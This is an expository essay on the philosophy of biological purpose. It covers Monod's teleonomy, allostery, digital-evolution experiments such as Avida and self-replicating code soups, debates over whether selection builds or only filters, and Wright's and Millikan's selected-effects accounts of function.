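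Allostery was one of the ideas that emerged in those years. An ordinary enzyme has a site that binds the molecule it acts on. An allosteric enzyme also has a second site, which binds a different molecule. When that molecule binds, the enzyme changes shape, and its first site works better or worse. The second molecule therefore acts as a signal without having to touch the first molecule.

The biologist Antoine Danchin (1987), in *Order and Necessity*, traces the idea to Jean-Pierre Changeux's work on threonine deaminase, the enzyme that carries out the first step in making the amino acid isoleucine in *E. coli*. Isoleucine controls the enzyme through negative feedback, as in a thermostat. When isoleucine accumulates, it binds to the enzyme and slows it down. When the supply falls, the enzyme speeds up again.

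In 1963 Monod, Changeux and François Jacob stressed that the signal need not resemble the molecule the enzyme acts on, or react with it. Spassov, in *Objectivité scientifique et réductionnisme chez Jacques Monod*, quotes their remark that this arbitrariness seems "almost shocking at first sight". It also makes allostery very useful, because almost any small molecule could in principle control almost any reaction. Fifty enzymes and a hundred small molecules would give 5,000 possible connections. If a molecule could control only reactions it took part in, a cell could have few control circuits.

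Suppose a bacterium makes more of an amino acid than it needs. A mutation alters the first enzyme in the pathway that makes it, so that the amino acid binds weakly to the enzyme and slows it by a tenth whenever there is a surplus. The cell wastes less energy and divides slightly sooner, and its descendants inherit the change. Later mutations may strengthen the binding. Another mutation might just as easily have made the enzyme respond to some irrelevant molecule, so that it slowed down at the wrong times. Both changes are chemically possible, but the first lasts because it helps the cell reproduce.

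Such a connection can also misfire. *E. coli* makes an enzyme that digests lactose when a molecule derived from lactose triggers an allosteric switch. Certain artificial compounds trigger the same switch, causing the bacterium to produce large amounts of an enzyme that cannot digest them. Monod called these inducers "gratuitous", a word that, according to Danchin, Monod borrowed from the novelist André Gide. The chemistry works as usual, so the response is a mistake only in relation to what the switch is for.

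Spassov uses the arbitrariness of these signals against Monod. Monod held that biologists could in principle describe teleonomy entirely in terms of the shapes and chemical properties of proteins. Spassov replies that the link between signal and reaction is physiological, since it depends on what the cell needs to survive, and that Monod's science therefore does not support his mechanistic philosophy. Spassov is right that a chemical description has limits. Chemistry can explain how isoleucine slows the enzyme, but not why cells have an enzyme that responds to isoleucine rather than to something else. Selection explains that by adding only the history of the cell's ancestors to the chemistry.

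### Whether copying came first

Monod's claim that faithful copying preceded purpose has held up less well. He attributed faithful copying to the structure of DNA, whose two strands fit together so that each can serve as a template for a new partner. Keller replies that DNA would not replicate at all on its own. In a living cell, enzymes build the new strand, while other mechanisms help to select the right unit, check the newest one, remove it if it does not fit, and repair any remaining mismatches. Others repair damage from ultraviolet light. This machinery is as purposeful as anything in the cell, so if copying always depended on it, copying could not have come before purpose.

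This problem is more serious if the first copying had to be accurate. Suppose each unit in a chain has a 1 per cent chance of being copied wrongly. About 37 per cent of the copies of a 100-unit chain will be perfect, but only about one in 23,000 copies of a 1,000-unit chain will be. Crude copying could therefore have been enough for short chains to evolve, and selection might then have favoured changes that made copying more accurate, allowing longer chains. So Monod could still be right that reproduction came before purpose if the first copying was crude, though how that copying began still has to be explained.

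Keller doubts that purpose began with reproduction. Natural selection requires stable things that reproduce, so the first cells must already have had ways of keeping themselves going. She draws on a 1962 essay by Herbert Simon, which proposed that simple stable systems combine, and that the combinations that hold together become parts of still larger systems. Allosteric molecules would have helped, because a protein that changes shape when one molecule binds to it may expose new places for others to attach. Even before anything reproduced, a part that made the whole more durable would have lasted along with it.

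Keller offers this only as a possibility. If it is correct, Monod had the order wrong. He was also wrong to say that natural selection was the only theory yet proposed that was consistent with the postulate of objectivity. But Keller's account also starts from matter without purposes and involves no foresight, so it too implies that purposes can arise where there were none. It is a bigger problem for Monod's definition of the teleonomic project, because a mechanism that kept something going before reproduction existed could not have had the transmission of information as its project.

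### Purpose or only its appearance

Danchin objected that Monod should not have admitted purpose at all. In a 1986 lecture marking the tenth anniversary of Monod's death, he recalled a stormy discussion between them on the subject. He called teleonomy a leftover piece of finalism, the belief that nature pursues ends, and judged it "not only useless but noxious". He thought the concept implies that living things have a kind of advance knowledge of what will suit them. Danchin would replace adaptation with "adequation", in which variants arise and the environment passively keeps whatever is not completely incompatible with it.

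The charge of advance knowledge does not fit Monod's definition, because a structure can help to transmit information without anyone or anything having anticipated it. The charge fits his vocabulary better, because a project is normally something a person has in mind. Monod himself admits that this makes teleonomy a deeply ambiguous notion. But Danchin's alternative, adequation, cannot explain why only the heart's pumping is a function, since its thumping is just as compatible with the environment. It also gives no reason to call it a mistake when a bacterium makes an enzyme it cannot use.

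Monod meant to explain real purposes. Whether he succeeded depends on what "project" means, which his comparison of the eye with a camera leaves unclear. A camera reflects an intention that someone had before it existed, but no intention preceded the eye. If a project requires a prior intention, Monod has explained only why eyes seem to have a purpose. If a project is just a contribution to passing on information, he has explained how eyes came to have one, but the comparison with the camera then implies more than he has shown.

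What a camera does helps explain why it exists, because its makers expected it to take pictures. The same is true of an eye, by the reasoning Lennox found in Darwin's paper on primroses. Monod relies on this similarity without stating it as a definition. It gives him a good case for saying that eyes are really for seeing, in the broad sense in which hearts are for pumping.

That case does not extend to every purpose. A monk who keeps a vow of celibacy is carrying out a project in the ordinary sense of the word, but it is hard to see his vow as part of a larger project of passing on his genes.

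## Can selection without foresight build purposeful organisation?

Monod's account relies on small useful changes accumulating, since no single accident would produce an eye. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins used a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", to show how much accumulation matters. The line has 28 characters, counting spaces, and each could be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28 possible phrases, or about 1.2 × 10^40. A computer that typed a billion random phrases a second would take about 4 × 10^23 years on average to produce the right one.

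Dawkins's program started with a random phrase, copied it many times with occasional errors, and kept the copy closest to the target line as the parent of the next generation. It reached the line in a few dozen generations. A simpler game shows why keeping partial matches takes fewer tries. A player rolls a 27-sided die for each character, keeps the correct characters, and rolls again for the rest. Completing the line takes about 105 rounds on average. If the player had to start afresh each round, all 28 characters would have to come up right at once, so their 1-in-27 chances would multiply.

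But Dawkins had put the target line into the program, which compared every copy with it. A phrase with half its letters right makes no sense, and it survived only because it resembled the target. Natural selection has no finished eye to compare partial eyes with, and Dawkins warned that the program was misleading in this respect. The program shows that keeping partial successes saves an enormous amount of time, but it assumes that there are partial successes worth keeping, which critics of natural selection doubt.

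### Rewards for simpler steps

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes experiments in which programs had no finished solution to copy. The software, Avida, runs up to 3,600 small programs that copy themselves one instruction at a time, with occasional errors. Each new copy replaces a neighbour or its own parent, so programs that copy themselves faster tend to spread. A program could earn extra processing time by solving any of nine logic problems, and Avida checked only the answer, not how the program had reached it. The hardest problem, EQU, was to compare two strings of 32 binary digits and output a 1 wherever they matched and a 0 wherever they differed.

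When all nine functions were rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU was rewarded, none of 50 did, even though these populations produced more distinct programs, an average of about 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million. In another 360 populations, one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded, in 36 different combinations. EQU evolved in 124 of these populations, and at least once under every combination. Its evolution therefore depended on rewards for some simpler functions, but not on a reward for any particular one.

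Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, and 18 of the steps up to then were harmful. The step just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform one of the simplest functions and cut its expected rate of reproduction by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, EQU disappeared. A planner might have accepted the loss in order to gain EQU, but this mutation happened by chance. The finished program had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. Almost all of the 35 were in place before EQU existed, and 22 of them also served simpler functions. So a part can be indispensable now even if it arrived at a different time from the others.

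The researchers supplied a hand-written ancestor that could already copy itself, a set of 26 instructions, and a table of rewards that rose with difficulty. They expected readers to complain that they had rigged the experiment, and replied that evolutionary theory requires simpler functions to be useful. That reply is fair, but it makes the result conditional. If there are useful intermediate steps, selection can follow them without anyone planning the route. Avida can't show whether there were such steps on the way to the eye, because that is a question about animals.

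### Copying that nobody wrote

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that had neither an ancestor nor rewards. It began with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes were instructions in the simple programming language it used. In each round the software paired strings at random, without measuring how well any of them was doing. It joined each pair, ran the result as a program, and cut it in two again. A running program could overwrite its own text or its partner's.

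Self-copying programs took over the population in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. In another 1,000 runs that stopped after 128 rounds, they took over only three times, so lucky starting strings were not the main cause. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutation. The researchers concluded that copiers arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

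Some of the same researchers have since revised that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that flags a copier as soon as it appears, and used it on a close variant of the language. Ordinary runs, in which programs interact, produced their first copier after about 5 million programs, compared with about 29 million for strings of purely random bytes. But when the researchers drew about half the bytes from the instructions, random strings took only 450,000, and one further adjustment cut this to 94,000. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find a copier, though copiers needed it to spread.

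The revised result fits Monod's sequence rather well, with chance producing the first copier and selection starting afterwards. It also shows why the weasel arithmetic can mislead. There are about 10^154 possible strings of 64 bytes, but roughly one in 29 million copies itself, and a random search can succeed by finding any one of those.

The results also depend on the programming language, which the experimenters chose. The first language had an instruction for copying a byte from one place to another. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, whose only instruction is based on subtraction. The shortest copier they could write in it was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version. When they planted one of these copiers, it often took over, but none arose from random strings in billions of executions. Any particular sequence of 25 bytes turns up about once in 10^60 tries, and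 even if many sequences would work, they may be too rare to find. It is not known whether chemistry on the early Earth was more like the first language or more like SUBLEQ.

Another of their experiments comes closer to producing a part with a function. The computer started running code at random points on a single tape of 65,536 bytes. The copiers that lasted had a long stretch of idle code followed by a short working loop. The researchers think the idle code helped because a program that starts halfway through a copier usually fails, and the idle code makes such a start less likely. It also takes up space, so fewer copies fit on the tape. If they are right, the idle code is there because it protects the loop, although nobody wrote or rewarded it.

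Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to calculate. A correct answer raised a program's chance of interacting with another from 0.3 to as much as 1, but did not copy the program. A program that solved its task but could not copy itself was eventually overwritten.

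Copying and calculation both evolved, and they affected each other. The first copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying, so as these copiers spread, the number of tasks solved fell. Later copiers used a built-in instruction that copies a whole block of memory. This took only a few bytes and left room for calculation. When the researchers removed that instruction and its close relatives, a longer copying loop evolved in its place.

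Populations that each worked on one polynomial in isolation solved at most 15 of the 32, all of them easy, although each had 32 times as many programs as a group in the main experiment. The groups did much better when one interaction in twenty drew its partner from the whole population, because programs that had solved easy polynomials could then seed the groups working on harder ones. Rewarding near misses, much as Dawkins's program did, made no significant difference, and the useful intermediate steps were solutions to other problems.

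Cicala and colleagues still supplied the polynomials, the groups and the odds of interacting, but nobody in these later experiments steered a mutation towards a solution. The experimenters designed an environment in which some programs did better than others, and natural selection also needs such an environment. Their choices limit what the experiments can show about the history of life, but do not introduce foresight into the process.

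### Filter or builder

A sieve can separate large stones from small ones, but it can't make a stone. The philosopher Elliott Sober gave a similar example in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). If a classroom admits only children who read at third-grade level, the rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why Sam, one of those children, can. Sober concluded that selection explains why a population consists of animals with a certain trait, but not why any one of them has it.

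Karen Neander replied in 1988, and again in 1995, that this overlooks cumulative selection. In Ayala's streptomycin example, killing the vulnerable cells looks like sieving, but the survivors multiplied, so the second mutation was almost certain to occur in a resistant cell. Selection changed which cells later mutations could occur in, and so helps explain how the combination arose. The classroom example has no equivalent, because admitting Sam does not produce more children like him.

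Neander is right about how complex traits arise, but that does not answer Sober's question about individuals. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012) reconstructs Sober's argument, which can be illustrated with a green beetle whose ancestors lived where selection favoured green over brown.

1. Selection explains why this beetle is green and not brown only if, had selection favoured brown, this same beetle would have been brown.
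2. Had selection favoured brown, the beetle's parent would have left no young, or would have left the same green young.
3. This beetle could not have had a different parent.
4. So if selection had favoured brown, this beetle would have been green or would never have existed.
5. So selection does not explain why it is green and not brown.

Birch rejects the first premise. Suppose leaves on the line and a train drivers' strike are both stopping a traveller from getting from London to Paris. Removing one obstacle alone would not have got her there, so by the test in the first premise neither explains why she is still in London. Or suppose predators kill every pale moth before it can breed. If a dark moth's parents had carried the pale gene, they would have died before breeding, so the moth would never have been born and would not have been pale. The test then absurdly implies that its parents'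 genes do not explain its colour.

Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions*, challenges Neander's supporters. If they say that this beetle would have been brown under different selection, they must explain what makes the imagined brown beetle the same individual, and Helgeson says they have not. He also points out that the two sides agree about the biology, and he sees nothing in Sober's argument that reduces selection to a sieve. One can therefore accept that selection builds complex traits while remaining undecided about Sam or the beetle.

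### Whether reproduction already has an end

Selection acts only on things that already reproduce, so it cannot explain how reproduction began. Edward Feser (2025), a philosopher who defends the views of Aristotle and Aquinas, builds on this point with an argument he credits to Peter Geach, John Haldane and Stephen Rothman. He argues that reproduction is irreducibly teleological, meaning that nobody can fully explain it without referring to ends. The most plausible definitions of life include reproduction, so he concludes that life is irreducibly teleological too.

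The argument correctly starts from the fact that selection did not produce the first copier in the random-code experiments. But selection does not explain rivers either, and that doesn't give rivers a purpose. The argument needs some further reason to think that reproduction involves a purpose.

Some Aristotelians argue that no animal produces an exact physical duplicate of itself, so producing young counts as reproduction only because the young belong to the same kind, and that a living thing's ends are part of what makes it the kind it is. But selection requires only that offspring resemble their parents in ways that affect how many offspring they leave in turn. Knierim and colleagues classed a program as a copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survived repeated copying, and lowering the threshold to about 20 made little difference to their results. They could apply this test without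 knowing what the program was for.

In *There is No Paradox of Evolution*, Kreider (2025) replies to Feser by distinguishing replicability from reproduction. He argues that reproduction is just replicability that selection has favoured, so things that could be copied came first and selection later produced eggs, seeds and parental care. That order seems right, though it leaves the origin of the first copying to chemistry.

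Another version of the objection is that selection presupposes striving, since animals compete by feeding, fleeing and courting, and they already do these things when selection acts on them. The Nature Institute's *Natural Selection and the Purposes of Life* therefore disputes the idea that selection has "tamed" teleology, so that biologists need not think of organisms as having aims of their own. Selection does act on striving animals in any recent generation, but it can also act where nothing strives. The programs in *Computational Life* competed for space only because each new copy overwrote what was there before. Striving could have developed from competition of that kind.

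### Ends in every cause

Feser (2010) makes a more basic argument, that even the simplest causal regularity is unintelligible unless the effect is an end towards which the cause is directed. If striking a match regularly produces fire and not ice, he thinks something about the match must direct it towards fire. Selection depends on countless regularities in physics and chemistry, so on this view it presupposes ends, however far back its history of copying goes.

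These ends do not require a designer. In *Aristotle's Revenge*, Feser contrasts a hammock that Tarzan makes out of liana vines with the vines themselves. The hammock's purpose comes from Tarzan, while the vines have their own tendencies. In *Oderberg on final causes*, Feser (2016) recommends articles by David Oderberg, who brings final causes into a current debate over the "physical intentionality" of causal powers. That debate is roughly about whether a glass's fragility is directed at breaking even if the glass never breaks.

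A naturalist can reply that matches simply produce fire when struck, and that calling the fire an end adds nothing. Feser will reject this because he thinks it leaves the regularity unexplained. But a naturalist can also grant the point without losing much. If every cause is directed at its usual effects, the heart is directed at thumping as well as pumping, and a stone is directed at the bottom of the well. Such widespread ends cannot explain why the heart's job is pumping rather than thumping. Feser distinguishes five levels of natural teleology, so he can say that a living thing's ends are of a higher kind than a stone's. But selection is meant to explain how those higher ends arose, and the argument about matches gives no reason to think it fails.

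Feser (2013) says that the serious questions in this dispute are metaphysical, not empirical. That is true of his own argument, since no experiment could show that a match is not directed towards fire. But someone can therefore accept his metaphysics and still believe that blind selection built the heart.

Other Aristotelians, including Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson, make the more modest claim that an organism's purposes depend on the typical life cycle of its kind. Woodford argues that their crucial disagreement with neo-Darwinians is over whether reproduction is an organism's ultimate aim. A philosopher could agree that selection explains how wolves came to hunt in packs and still hold that the purpose of hunting depends on how wolves live now. This philosopher would accept that selection produced the wolves' purposes but dispute the status of those purposes.

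### Thomas Nagel's natural teleology

Thomas Nagel (not the Ernest Nagel who analysed goal-directed systems) objects instead that selection leaves too much to luck. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he argues that physics and chemistry cannot fully account for consciousness, reasoning and the ability to recognise value, because a complete physical description of an animal would leave out what its experiences are like. If so, a purely physical history of evolution is incomplete too, since evolution produced conscious animals. He adds that a satisfactory explanation must show that such animals did not appear by fluke.

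Nagel is an atheist and does not want to explain this by a divine plan. He suggests that nature might have teleological laws, which would make some events more likely because they lead towards life and mind. Suppose that at some point physics leaves ten equally likely outcomes open, and only one leads towards conscious animals. A teleological law might raise the chance of that outcome from one in ten to two in ten. If the same happened at twenty successive points, the whole path would become about a million times as likely. This would not require a planner or a future event that causes an earlier one, but it would require that physics not already determine the outcome at each point.

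If the favoured events were mutations, they would no longer be random in Ayala's sense, because where they led would affect how often they occurred. Nagel's idea is therefore closer to an empirical claim than Feser's is, but it is very hard to test, because a biologist would need to know which mutations lead towards consciousness, and Nagel does not say. The general pattern of evolution also gives the idea little support, since bacteria have flourished for billions of years without showing any sign of becoming conscious.

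In his review of Nagel's book, Sober rejected the demand that an explanation show its subject was likely. How the balls fell can explain why a woman won the lottery, even though her chance was one in ten million. Nagel thinks mind is too remarkable to be explained this way, but its importance to us is not evidence that it was likely to appear.

Nagel's point about experience is stronger. The experiments show that selection can assemble parts that work together, but not how an organised thing comes to feel or want anything. If physics cannot explain that, selection acting on physical differences may not fully explain conscious purposes such as wanting to play the cello. Teleological laws might make brains more likely to evolve, but by themselves they would not explain why brains have experiences at all, which Nagel treats as a separate question.

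## Wright's analysis of function

Even if selection can build a heart without foresight, it is still open to doubt whether the heart is *for* pumping. In 1973 Larry Wright, who had also analysed goal-directed behaviour, proposed a definition that would settle such doubts. To say that the function of X is Z, he argued, means that

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

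Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from their having hearts, so pumping is the heart's function. The thumping also results from having a heart, but it does not explain why animals have one.

Wright's definition was unusually short. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, an essay marking the twentieth anniversary of Wright's paper, recalls that definitions from the 1960s ran to at least six lines and four variables. Writers such as Carl Hempel had assumed that explaining something means inferring it from laws and other facts. On that view, explaining hearts by their pumping requires inferring that an animal has a heart from its need to circulate blood. *Functional explanation*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that this inference fails because an artificial pump would do as well. Wright required less of an explanation, only that it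 say why one thing is there rather than some alternative. In one of his later examples, an engine has two intake valves per cylinder because two let in air and fuel more easily than one. This explains why there are two valves rather than one, but not why there aren't three.

Wright wanted a single sense of "function" that would fit both organs and artefacts without mentioning anyone's conscious intentions. A definition based on what a maker intended would give hearts functions only if someone had made them, and one based on what helped an animal's ancestors to breed would give thermostats no function. Clause (a) mentions neither makers nor ancestors, and leaves open how doing Z came to explain why X is there.

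In an epilogue to the collection *Functions* (Huneman, 2013), Wright recalls that his main motive was the broader one of showing that people can also properly explain things by their consequences. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had objected that only earlier events can explain how something came about. Explaining hearts by their pumping need not involve backward causation, because the hearts of past animals were pumping long before today's hearts grew.

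### What each clause excludes

Suppose a soldier's belt buckle stops a bullet and saves his life. Stopping the bullet is a consequence of the buckle's being there, so the case meets clause (b). But the buckle would have been there even if nobody had fired at him, so the case fails clause (a), and stopping bullets is not the buckle's function.

Animals can be lucky in the same way. Godfrey-Smith describes fruit flies discussed by the biologist Richard Levins. Heat makes many invertebrates develop faster and end up smaller. Small flies lose moisture more easily, so a fly does better to be large where the air is dry. For one population in the Middle East, the hot places are the humid ones, so the flies grow large in the dry places, where they need to. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, and the same chemistry makes the flies small where they should be large. The Middle Eastern flies benefit,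 but the benefit does not explain why they have this chemistry, which Godfrey-Smith regards as an unavoidable result of how their bodies work. He concludes that adjusting the flies' size is not the chemistry's function.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher would not require clause (a). He imagines a machine that works only because a loose screw has fallen inside and connected two parts. The designer never realised that the machine needed this connection, yet Kitcher holds that making it is the screw's function, because the machine as a whole requires it. Intuitions differ here, but Wright's view usefully distinguishes luck from deliberate choice. Suppose a mechanic later finds the screw, sees what it does and leaves it in place. On Kitcher's view the screw's function stays the same, while on Wright's the connection was luck until the mechanic decided to keep the screw, which seems a better description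 of what happened.

Clause (b) deals with a different kind of case, such as oxygen in the blood. The oxygen is there because it combines with haemoglobin, the protein that carries it, so combining with haemoglobin meets clause (a). But it would be odd to call that the oxygen's function, since the oxygen is there to release energy in the animal's cells. Combining with haemoglobin fails clause (b) because it is how the oxygen comes to be in the blood, not a consequence of its being there. Releasing energy meets both clauses because it is such a consequence and also helps explain why animals have blood that carries oxygen.

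### Choosing a thing for its results

Wright used consequence-selection, choosing a thing for its results, to explain how clause (a) can be true of both knives and kidneys. A cook who buys a knife because it will slice tomatoes selects it for its consequences. Someone who picks the red beads out of a jar because a psychologist asked for them is only telling one colour from another. Selection in Wright's sense has to involve some advantage, even if nobody states it.

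If animals with better kidneys left more young because those kidneys cleared more waste from the blood, then animals have such kidneys because of what the kidneys do, even though nobody chose them. Wright thought this resembled the cook's choice closely enough for "function" to mean the same in both cases. On this view, conscious choice is only one way a thing's consequences can explain its presence.

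The cook acts on what she expects the knife to do, and she may be wrong, whereas natural selection depends only on what kidneys have done. In 2013 Wright narrowed this difference by pointing out that most complex products involve little foresight. Their features emerge from many people's decisions and mistakes, and often nobody anticipates the final form until late in the process. This applies to cars and telephones, but less to a shelf that someone designs and builds in an afternoon.

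### The ripple in the conveyor belt

In one of his 1973 examples, Wright shows how an accident could acquire a function. An earthquake leaves a ripple in a factory's conveyor belt, the ripple turns out to sort the company's transistors, and the company keeps it for that reason.

Suppose the earthquake happens on a Monday. That afternoon the ripple already sorts transistors, but only the earthquake explains why it is there, so sorting is not yet its function. If the ripple had been useless, the engineers would have flattened the belt by Friday. Its sorting now explains why it is still there, so sorting has become its function, although its shape has not changed. This answers the question of origin on a small scale, since the ripple now has a purpose although no purpose produced it. But the company already had purposes, so the example shows only how a new purpose can arise where others exist.

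A mutation can go through the same steps without a company. Suppose a copying error makes one plant's leaves slightly bitter, and caterpillars eat less of it than of its neighbours. Repelling caterpillars is a consequence of the bitterness, but the leaves are bitter because of the copying error, so at this stage the benefit is luck. The plant sets more seed, and so do its bitter offspring. A hundred generations later, most plants in the meadow are bitter because bitterness kept caterpillars off their ancestors. Both clauses of Wright's analysis now hold, and repelling caterpillars is what the bitterness is for. It may be impossible to say in which generation this became true, just as it is impossible to say when bitter plants became common.

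Wright later decided that he had been wrong to include the ripple. What it does played no part in how it got there, so he concluded that it fails clause (a). He conceded only that, in the right circumstances, the company could have had reason to design such a ripple into the belt if the earthquake had not produced one. He also saw no close parallel to the ripple among natural functions.

He conceded too much. Wright himself points out that "is there" usually does not mean "exists at all", and what the ripple does can explain why it is still there without explaining how it arose. Godfrey-Smith similarly distinguishes the original establishment of a trait from its recent maintenance by selection, and he identifies the trait's function with the effects that have maintained it.

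But the ripple differs from the bitter leaves because the factory has a single ripple that persists, while every plant grows its own leaves. Wright's later example of motorcycle brakes is closer to the plants. The first motorcycles had only a rear brake. When riders needed more stopping power, the easiest solution was a front brake with its own control. Riders then found it easier and safer to control the brakes independently, and manufacturers kept the arrangement. A motorcycle built today has separate controls because of what they do for the rider, though Wright thinks it almost certain that nobody first fitted them for that reason.

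### Things that stay because of what they do

Christopher Boorse replied to Wright in *Wright on functions* (1976) with cases that meet both clauses although nothing in them seems to have a function. In one, a hose breaks and leaks gas, which knocks out the scientist who would have repaired the hose. The break is still there because it lets out gas, and the escaping gas is a consequence of the break. By Wright's formula, letting out gas is therefore the function of the break. In another, obesity keeps a man from exercising, and he stays obese because he does not exercise. By the same reasoning, preventing exercise is the function of his obesity.

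In the best-known counterexample, which involves no people, a stick floating down a stream brushes against a rock and creates an eddy that pins it there. The stick is there because it makes the eddy, and the eddy is a consequence of the stick's being there. Godfrey-Smith and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy both give a version in which a small stone props up a larger one, which keeps the current from washing the small stone away. If the stick and the small stone have functions, the formula explains the origin of purpose too easily, because purposes would arise wherever something happened to get stuck.

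Wright accepted in 2013 that such cases are a real difficulty, and described another. An electric current may flow through a man's body because it stops him letting go of a metal post, which would break the circuit. The current flows because of one of its consequences, but it does not flow *in order to* paralyse his hand.

All these things arose for some other reason and persist because of what they do. Reading clause (a) as a claim only about how a thing arose, as Wright did when he gave up the ripple, would exclude the leak, the stick and the current. But this narrower reading still admits some processes that spread. In a forest fire, today's flames arose because yesterday's flames set light to the neighbouring trees. Burning trees are a consequence of flames, yet flames are not for burning trees.

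The philosopher Ruth Millikan added the requirements that the thing belong to a lineage of copies and that selection help explain why it exists. Here selection means that things with some feature left more copies than competitors without it. The stick has no ancestors, and the flames did not spread by outdoing some other variety of flame. The copying requirement is needed to exclude the stick, because a stream that carries off most sticks and keeps the few that make the right eddy selects in a weak sense. Godfrey-Smith adopts Millikan's requirements, which work for hearts and bitter leaves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the general idea of Wright's analysis survives in accounts based on natural selection.

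This repair makes the analysis less general. It excludes the ripple, and apparently also a brace that someone rigs up once to support an antenna, although the brace is plainly for supporting the antenna. Godfrey-Smith's own example of the lost generality is learning, as analysed by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a dog learns that the jingle of keys means a walk. A brain state that responds to the jingle comes to control the dog's running to the door because it indicates that someone has picked up the keys. This fits Wright's formula well, but the brain state is not a copy of earlier states that controlled running in the same way.

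Wright preferred a different repair. He now holds that an effect is a function only if it is good for something and its being good helps explain why the thing is there. He calls this a "virtue etiology" (an etiology is a causal history). Cookers have splashbacks because splashbacks make cleaning easier, which is good for people who cook. The escaping gas does nobody any good. Even if the scientist had been planning a murder and the gas happened to save a life, that benefit would not be why the break remained. On this account the brace can have a function, and so can the ripple if clause (a) can be about persistence.

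But the repair depends on what "good" means when nobody is there to judge. For artefacts, Wright derives it from the human activities they serve. For the traits of organisms, he takes it to be an advantage in the struggle for survival. If an advantage is just whatever helped ancestors to leave more descendants, the definition doesn't assume an earlier purpose, but for organs the repair then differs little from Millikan's. If an advantage is something more, Wright needs to explain what makes life go well for a plant.

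In *Functions*, a review of Huneman's collection, Davies (2014) summarises Wright as now holding that genuine explanations by purpose must appeal to the values and abilities of agents. Taken strictly, this would mean that the bitter leaves have no function, since plants are presumably not agents. Wright does treat agency as the source of purpose's significance, but he also holds that natural selection can support explanations by function without any agent's action or design. He can therefore keep his single sense of "function", though "good" has to cover both what suits a cook and what helps a plant to multiply.

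### Parts that cannot do what they are for

The formula also denies functions to some things that have them. The eyes of someone blind from birth are for seeing, although they have never seen anything. They fail clause (b) because seeing is not a consequence of their being there, and they fail clause (a), read literally, because they do not see. This is a serious fault because, without a function, the eyes cannot be called defective.

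Wright's later view that functions belong to kinds offers a solution. Some stopwatches have an extra hand that can be stopped separately, so that the user can time several things at once. Even if the owner never times anything, the extra hand is there because of what hands of that kind do for people who use them. The same can be true if the hand has jammed. For eyes, Wright's clauses apply to human eyes in general, which are there because they see.

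Something other than seeing must then make the blind person's eyes count as eyes, or the account will be circular. Ancestry can do this, since the eyes developed from genes inherited from people whose eyes worked. A jammed stopwatch likewise shares its design with stopwatches that run.

Assigning functions to kinds does not help when nothing of the kind has ever worked. Suppose an inventor builds a flying machine with flapping wings of a design that has never flown and never could. The wings are for flying, but flying cannot explain why they are there. The inventor's belief that they would work explains it, much as the alchemist's belief explained why she heated lead. Natural selection produces nothing similar, because it cannot favour an organ for an effect that no organ of its kind has ever had. The function of some artefacts therefore depends on what someone had in mind, and Wright's single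 definition cannot cover them without mentioning it.

The move to kinds also affects whose purposes these are. Wright imagines a duck called Sonya. Ducks have webbed feet in order to swim, he writes, but Sonya has them only *because* webbed feet help ducks to swim, since nothing she does with her own feet helped cause her to have them. He assigns the benefit that explains the trait to the species, and notes that some traits help animals to breed but harm the individuals that have them. Given the example of the cub-killing lion, it seems better to assign the benefit to a lineage, as with Monod's definition, but either way the benefit need not be Sonya's. However, Wright thinks that when Sonya paddles to the shore, she herself is acting in order to reach it, and that an observer can recognise this without knowing anything about how ducks evolved.

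## Functions as selected effects, and what they leave out

An individual duck's webbed feet are for swimming because of what webbed feet did for earlier ducks. Wright reached this conclusion by assigning functions to kinds of thing. Millikan and Neander made ancestry part of the definition of function. On their selected-effects theories, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it.

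Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough version of a definition from her 1984 book. A thing has a proper function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, those earlier things did F partly because of the features it copied, and it exists because they did F. She adds a separate clause for things that take their functions from whatever produced them. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends a similar theory of biological functions, on which the heart's function is whatever hearts did that helped an animal's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led selection to favour the genes for hearts.

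Both definitions turn Wright's "because" into a claim about past causes. The philosopher Garson uses the example of zebras, whose stripes probably deter biting flies. Tsetse flies, for instance, avoid landing on striped surfaces. If selection favoured stripes for this reason, deterring flies is still the function of a zebra's stripes in a zoo without flies.

In the seventeenth century, William Harvey discovered what the heart does without knowing about natural selection, so Wright and others argued that "function" cannot mean "selected effect". Millikan replies that she is not analysing what people mean by the word. Similarly, gold is the element with atomic number 79, although people could recognise it long before they knew about atoms. Neander does analyse meaning, but only what modern biologists mean, and Harvey was not one of them. Millikan's approach gives less weight to imaginary counterexamples,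 just as a chemist need not worry about imaginary substances that look like gold.

### A heart that cannot pump

The main attraction of these theories is that they allow a thing to have a function it can't perform, as with the eyes of someone blind from birth. Garson explains that a heart's function depends on its history, and its present condition only affects whether it can perform that function. A heart whose muscle has died is therefore still for pumping, and it is defective because it can't pump.

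A trait can even fail to perform its function most of the time. Millikan notes that a typical mating display may not attract a mate. Suppose only one display in twenty succeeds, but males that display still leave more young than males that don't. Selection will favour displaying, so the display is for attracting mates even though it usually fails. A definition based on what such displays usually achieve would not count attracting mates as their function.

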